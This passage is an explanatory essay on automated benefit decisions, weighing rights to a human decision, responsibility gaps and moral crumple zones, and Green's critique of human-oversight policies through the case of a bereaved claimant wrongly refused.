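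CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) argues that a law meant to save money will push the system towards refusals. The intended savings do not prove this, because more accurate reviews could also cut spending. The advocacy group makes a stronger point about the government's promise to automate only "straightforward" decisions. The law does not define the word, so the ministry decides which cases are simple, and a disability that varies from week to week can look simple on a form.

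### Software that reads emotions at work

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. This limits how employers can use software to check whether their staff show enough compassion. The Act's drafters doubted the science behind emotion inference, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

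Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not stop it from tracking customers' anger. A benefits agency in the EU therefore could not score a caseworker's warmth from her voice. It might lawfully use software to detect distress in a claimant's voice, but this would be a high-risk use with its own legal duties, and the agency would have to tell the claimant about it. The ban would not cover analysis of the words in a claimant's letter, because text is not biometric data.

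California has a similar law. From 1 January 2027, AB 1883 will prohibit employers from using AI-powered workplace surveillance to recognise or predict someone's emotional state, with a safety exception whose scope is still unclear, according to the National Law Review.

These limits rule out an easy way of auditing compassion, which is to have software score how caseworkers sound. That is probably a small loss, because a caseworker who knew the software was listening could learn to sound sorry, and the score would not show whether she had asked about the funeral.

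### Is there a right to a human decision?

The idea behind these laws, that people should have a right to a human decision, is disputed. One argument for the right is based on dignity. In *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017), Meg Leta Jones traces a European tradition of regarding fully automated judgement as an affront to people because it treats them as collections of data. On this view, the bereaved woman has grounds for complaint even if the software is right, because nobody considered her case.

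A rushed human review can offend dignity just as much. Someone who approves her refusal in 1.2 seconds has not considered her either, so the argument supports a right to real attention more than a right to a human sign-off. It doesn't settle whether that attention must come before the decision or could come on appeal.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021) draw on American ideas of due process and on European law to argue for a right to contestation, meaning the ability to challenge a decision and get an answer. To challenge a decision, a person must know roughly how it was made. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data, in a case that began when an Austrian phone company refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month. With such an explanation, the bereaved woman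 could learn that the program had counted funeral gifts as income, then challenge the decision by sending the undertaker's invoice.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) rejects a general right to a human decision. He considers four possible justifications for one. People might decide more accurately than machines, offer better opportunities to take part and hear reasons, or treat each case more individually. Machine decisions might also harm people other than those they concern. Huq finds that none of these justifies a general right. Human officials also make mistakes, rely on generalisations and often give poor reasons, while a machine may be more accurate across the whole population.

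He proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a score is calibrated if its predictions come true as often as they should:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s$$

Here $S$ is the score and $Y = 1$ means the prediction was right. If a system gives 1,000 claimants a 95 per cent chance of being ineligible, about 950 should turn out to be ineligible. The right Huq proposes is broader than this formula, because he also wants it to address due process, privacy and discrimination.

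The other 50 claimants in that example are eligible, so if the agency refuses everyone with that score, all 50 lose a benefit they should have received, even though the system is perfectly calibrated. The score doesn't distinguish them from the ineligible claimants, so someone must find another fact about each case. Calibration also depends on what the agency counts as a correct answer, and under its income rule the bereaved woman's refusal would appear in the statistics as a success.

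The evidence on overrides suggests that Huq's argument is stronger in some fields than in others. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm, so a bail defendant might reasonably prefer a well-tested forecast. But a benefits claimant often has a document that would settle her case, and she needs someone with the authority to consider it.

The two rights can also work together. A right to a well-tested system could protect some of the people who never ask for a review, if regulators audited the software without waiting for complaints. A right to have a person reconsider a challenged decision would still help those whose circumstances the software could not record. With both rights, software would handle routine approvals, and the law would require a human decision before a refusal only where the refusal would cause harm that is hard to undo.

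### Does any law require compassion?

None of these laws requires compassion. Suppose a caseworker opens the bereaved woman's file, telephones her, listens to what she says about her father and then refuses the benefit because the rules count every deposit. The caseworker would satisfy the standard of meaningful human involvement even if she felt nothing. European regulators would ask about her authority and competence, and the AI Act will also require training and support. California requires only corroboration, and only in employment.

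A reviewer can also change the result only as far as the rules on benefits allow. If those rules count funeral gifts as income and allow no exceptions, the reviewer must give the woman the same answer as the software, even though she has a right to human intervention.

Some older principles of administrative law come closer to protecting mercy. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the House of Lords held that an English authority with discretion may adopt a general policy but must not refuse to listen to someone who has something new to say. Germany applies a similar idea to software in its general law on administrative procedure, which permits a fully automated decision only where another law authorises it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement.

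A separate German rule for social benefits allows full automation if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. The agency must also take account of important facts that the claimant supplies and the automated procedure would not have found. This comes closest to what the bereaved woman needs. If she wrote to the agency about the funeral, it would have to consider her letter even if the program had no field for that information. The rule does not require anyone to care, and it helps only if she writes. South Africa's High Court similarly ordered the state to let people present new evidence on appeal.

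Rules that reserve discretion for people also give governments a reason to remove that discretion. New Zealand's ministry explained that discretionary powers in its benefits law prevented further automation unless the law changed. A legislature could authorise software to use those powers, or replace them with fixed rules that software can apply. Under fixed rules, a person could review every refusal and still have no lawful way to make an exception for a funeral.

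## Who is responsible when a machine recommends and a person approves?

A clerk spends 67 seconds on a bereaved woman's file, a pace set by his manager, and approves the refusal that the software recommends. A vendor wrote the software, which counts funeral gifts as income. A minister decided to use it, and the legislature passed the law it applies. If the refusal causes the woman to fall behind on her rent, each of them can blame someone else.

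"Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the harm, who deserves blame, who owes compensation, or who must explain the decision and correct it. These can be different people. A clerk who signs a wrongful refusal helps cause the harm even if he couldn't have known the refusal was wrong. An employer may owe compensation for an employee's honest mistake. A minister who took office last week deserves no blame for a predecessor's software, but still has to explain it to parliament and get it fixed.

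All five contributed to the woman being refused, but who is to blame depends on how the rules treat funeral gifts. If the rules exclude these gifts from income, the vendor's program misapplies the law, the agency failed to notice, and the manager left the clerk no time to catch the mistake. The agency then owes the woman her missed payments and should cover the cost of her late rent, because she has no contract with the vendor and no way of finding out who wrote the faulty line. If the rules count every deposit as income, the refusal was lawful and the agency probably owes her nothing. Any blame then belongs to the legislature, or to a minister who knew of such cases and didn't propose a change.

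### Harm that nobody controlled

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can do harm for which nobody deserves blame. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose what to do. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because no user expects a candle to do that.

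A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines office lifts that adapt to traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the usual conditions for being blamed for a harm.

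The program that refused the bereaved woman leaves no such responsibility gap. People wrote its rules, and anyone with access can read the line that adds up the deposits. Robodebt's averaging was equally easy to read. Matthias himself notes that people can inspect and correct systems built from explicit rules.

A model that had learned from past refusals would be closer to his example, since even its vendor might be unable to explain the woman's score. But the gap would still be narrower than it looks, because the vendor could have predicted that the model would wrongly refuse some people, and the agency could have measured how many, even though nobody could have predicted her refusal. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a lift maker might be responsible for selling the system without properly warning of its dangers. Similarly, an agency that knows 10 per cent of its refusals are wrong, and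 makes no effort to find them, is to blame for the errors even though it didn't choose the victims.

Matthias rejects having a person check every output as a way to close the gap for software that diagnoses lung cancer, because the software is meant for places that have no specialist. He argues that if every machine could have an expert to supervise it, nobody would need the machine. This argument goes too far for a benefits office, where software can save time on easy approvals while people examine the refusals. But it does apply to an agency that buys software to replace its caseworkers and then asks the few who remain to check everything.

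### The clerk as a crumple zone

A reviewer can also fill the gap in responsibility by taking the blame for a failure he had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls such a person a moral crumple zone because he protects the automated system by absorbing blame, as the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling in a crash.

Elish's examples are mostly accidents. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

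*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a case from Detroit that is closer to welfare administration. Police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief, who had helped decide to use the system, had also admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

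Elish considers blaming the human operator more than scapegoating, because the way organisations define a system's job helps to put the blame there. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over. If a crash follows such a handover, only the pilot can officially have failed. The same happens when an agency calls its software's output a recommendation, because every wrongful refusal then counts as a clerk's mistake.

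Some operators escape blame. When a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. The benefit scandals also emerged slowly, through courts and inquiries, and in the Netherlands the government resigned. A clerk is probably more likely to be blamed after a single shocking case, such as a claimant's death, when reporters want a culprit the same day. But Elish studied a few famous accidents and how the public saw them, so her work can't show how often operators escape blame or how courts would assign liability.

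A clerk still deserves blame for what follows if he has the time, the undertaker's invoice and the power to reverse the refusal, but signs it because he wants to go home. Green would reduce frontline staff's accountability without removing it. He would ask whether the agency should have been using the algorithm at all, and whether anyone could reasonably expect staff to oversee it.

### Reasons and a responsible person

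Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, want designers to prevent responsibility gaps. They set two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires every outcome to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and to accept responsibility for its effects.

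Suppose the legislature set an income limit to reserve the benefit for people who can't support themselves. Money paid directly to an undertaker doesn't support anyone, but the program can't respond to that fact, so it fails the tracking condition. Adding a clerk helps only if the clerk and the program together would respond to the invoice, and they would not do so in a 67-second review. A better definition of income could satisfy the condition without anyone opening the file, so meaningful control in this sense is different from having a person in the loop.

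The agency may also fail the tracing condition, even though the clerk's name is on the letter. He doesn't know how the program defines income. The vendor's engineer knows but has never met a claimant, and the minister has seen only a summary of the expected savings. The agency could fix this by naming an official who must understand the calculation and read the audits, and who has the power to suspend the program.

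The weak point of the tracking condition is its reliance on "relevant" moral reasons. A minister who wants to cut spending could say that the program responds perfectly to a legitimate concern for taxpayers. The condition is a useful test once people agree on what the benefit is for, but it can't settle disagreements about that purpose.

### Forty-one policies that rely on a person

Governments have often answered worries about algorithms by requiring human oversight. Green collected 41 documents that do this for public-sector algorithms. They are 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about risk tools in US criminal justice and Allegheny County's child welfare system. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The EU's AI Act, adopted after Green wrote, relies on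 the same idea.

His first claim is that people can't do the oversight these policies ask of them. Much of his evidence concerns automation bias and harmful overrides. He also cites research in which London police judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they really were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In one experiment, people were worse at noticing a model's errors when they could see how it worked.

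One of his findings matters especially for compassion. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A benefits clerk who sees a fraud score might therefore think more about fraud and less about the claimant's rent, even if the clerk decides the score is wrong. None of those experiments involved benefits, so this is only a plausible inference.

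Reviewers may also get worse over time. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. A clerk who sees only proposed refusals may forget what an ordinary family's bank statement looks like. If that happens, the agency that designed the job is more responsible than the clerk.

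Green also thinks the policies contradict themselves. Agencies adopt algorithms for consistency and then ask staff to be flexible, without saying how much of each they want. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to show a judge a score that is not allowed to change any sentence.

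His second claim is that oversight requirements make flawed systems look legitimate. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics pointed to its limits, the service called it a "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency that describes its algorithm in both ways can credit it for good results and blame staff for bad ones.

Green believes the problem would remain even if reviewers were excellent, because good supervision makes it harder to argue that an unjust system should not exist. A successful hardship panel can likewise make it harder to argue against a bad rule.

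The evidence for this second claim is weaker. Green shows that courts and agencies cite human oversight when they defend algorithms, but he doesn't compare them with governments that don't require it. Without the requirement, some of these agencies might have adopted the same software with no human reviewer.

### Proof and approval before use

Green's proposal for "institutional oversight" would not abolish human review, but it would make the agency responsible for assessing an algorithm before using it for a high-stakes decision. The agency must first rule out any use that violates basic rights, however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, it must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judging trustworthiness by rigorous tests on that particular task and open access to the algorithm's code and data.

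Software can do most or all of the work when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. People should decide alone when the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, Green would leave the decision to people unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

An agency that plans to combine software and staff must also test them together. It could start with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then test the officials who will do the job. After launch, it would keep checking, for example, whether overrides differ by race and whether staff still feel morally responsible for their decisions.

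The agency must then publish its justification and win approval from the public or an elected body. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get the City Council's permission. For US state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing process for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final rule responds to them.

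This would probably have stopped Robodebt. If officials had tried the averaging method on a few hundred old cases with payslips, they would have seen that it produced false debts. A vote would also have forced the government to face its lawyers' warning that it needed new legislation. British families might have been helped too, because a duty to seek fresh approval for major changes would have given someone at HMRC a reason to notice the longer search period.

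But the funeral program could pass the accuracy tests if the law counts every deposit as income. Then only the public stage might help the woman, if a welfare adviser read the definition of income and asked about funerals. Elected bodies can also approve harsh systems, especially when the people affected are poor and few. New Zealand's rushed benefits law suggests that a vote alone is a weak safeguard.

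### What a reviewer is still for

Green's first claim is too strong if "can't" means "never". Allegheny's hotline workers often resisted faulty scores, and social work teams in Colorado seem to have made better choices with a score than without one. Green mentions the Allegheny study but gives more weight to research that found the opposite. His proposal is compatible with both sets of findings, because it lets an agency rely on reviewers once the agency has shown that they help with that decision.

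A reviewer may also matter to the claimant in ways that error rates don't measure. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human control for concentrating on the official who uses the system. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can still understand it, question it and influence it. A clerk who never speaks to the bereaved woman may improve the agency's accuracy without helping her do any of these things.

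*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among people subject to power that those who hold that power exercise it rightfully. Accuracy is not enough to secure this belief, because a correct decision can still seem arbitrary to someone who gets no reasons and cannot challenge it. Abiri recommends plain-language letters for serious decisions and an impartial second review with published deadlines. The reviewer should have access to the system and be able to correct both the outcome and the rule behind it.

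That last power matters because Abiri defines legitimacy by what people believe, so an agency could in principle gain legitimacy by providing sympathetic listeners who change nothing. The bereaved woman needs someone who can reverse the decision to refuse her and tell the people who write the rules that other families will have the same problem.

The EDPS describes Johann Laux's proposal to build distrust into oversight. Laux starts from the same evidence as Green. He accepts that reviewers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and wants to design their role with that in mind. Democracies likewise hold elections and separate powers because officials may fail or abuse their position, which gives people better grounds for trust.

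Besides rotation and shared decisions, Laux would require agencies to justify each reviewing role with evidence, limit the power of any one oversight body, let people appeal or sue when oversight fails, and publish how well oversight works. He recognises that these measures can conflict. An auditor who must leave after two years takes her experience with her, and a group may magnify its members' mistakes instead of correcting them. He also warns that testing reviewers requires people to agree on what a good outcome is, and they agree more easily about injuries than about fairness.

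### Mercy that nobody voted for

People who value democratic accountability have a different reason to distrust a merciful clerk. An elected legislature sets the income limit, decides what the benefit will cost and answers to voters for both. A clerk who ignores the limit for people he pities spends public money on terms that no voter approved. Green acknowledges this unease about unelected officials whose personal morality affects how the state treats people. From this point of view, Lipsky's account of officials whose decisions become policy describes a serious problem.

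The clerk can often justify using his own judgement. If the law contains a hardship exception, the legislature asked for that judgement, and he carries out its decision by using it. If the law refers only to "income" and nobody considered funerals, someone has to decide what the word covers. Aristotle's test is to consider what the legislator would have said, which at least keeps the clerk's attention on the purpose of the law and away from his own preferences.

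Removing the clerk may pass that decision to the vendor's programmer, who translates "income" as "every deposit", rather than back to elected representatives. The clerk's exception at least affects only one file and has his name on it. Abiri's demand for a visible public author of the rules therefore applies to the vendor's code at least as much as to the clerk's exceptions.

The objection succeeds when the legislature has considered the exception and rejected it. Suppose parliament debated funeral gifts and voted to count them. A clerk who quietly pays every bereaved claimant is overruling parliament, however decent his motives. He can help the woman appeal, report how the rule is affecting people or refuse to work on such cases, but he can't claim a right to change the law in private. Where the law gives officials discretion, they could publish how many exceptions they make and why, so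 that elected members could see the exceptions and stop them if they disagree.

### Dividing the duties

A workable division of responsibility gives each party the duties it has the power to carry out. In the table, "agency" includes the manager and the minister.

| | Duties | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Read the file, contact the claimant if a fact is missing, give reasons, report rules that cause hardship | Carelessness or favouritism, if the job allowed a proper review |
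| Agency | Test software and staff together, fund enough time, name an official who can suspend the system, look for similar cases after an error | All wrongful decisions, including compensation, whoever made the mistake |
| Vendor | Disclose known errors and every change, keep records that let others reconstruct a decision | Defects and misleading claims, by reimbursing the agency |
| Lawmaker | Approve the system in public, define terms such as income, state where officials may make exceptions, respond when exceptions pile up | Injustice in the rules themselves |

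The agency bears the most responsibility because it controls the conditions in which everyone else works. A vendor can put a warning on the clerk's screen, but only the agency can give him more than 67 seconds to review a recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the EU's law for dividing responsibility for automation bias unevenly and focusing on the companies that supply AI systems.

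Making the agency pay for every wrongful decision also spares the woman from proving who was at fault. But if the agency pays only people who appeal, leaving errors uncorrected may cost it less than review. Suppose each of 200 wrongful refusals costs the claimant £500 in late rent and bank charges, on top of the missed benefit, and one in ten claimants appeals and wins. The agency pays £10,000 in compensation for these costs. A proper review of all 2,000 refusals would take 667 hours and cost about £16,700 at £25 an hour.

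If the agency had to compensate all 200 people, it would owe £100,000. A review that caught only 40 per cent of the errors would save £40,000 in compensation, more than twice its cost. The duty to look for similar cases makes this possible, because most of the 200 will never ask.

The strongest objection to this division is that it depends on the lawmaker, whom the woman can influence least. The agency owes compensation only for wrongful decisions, and the lawmaker defines which those are. A legislature that wanted to spend less could count every deposit as income and abolish all exceptions. The clerk, the agency and the vendor could then perform every duty in the table, and the woman would still have no benefit and nobody to claim against. Courts can sometimes strike down such a rule, as in South Africa, but applicants there are still waiting for the system to change. Otherwise, she would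 have to persuade voters, most of whom will never claim the benefit, that money for a funeral should not count as income.
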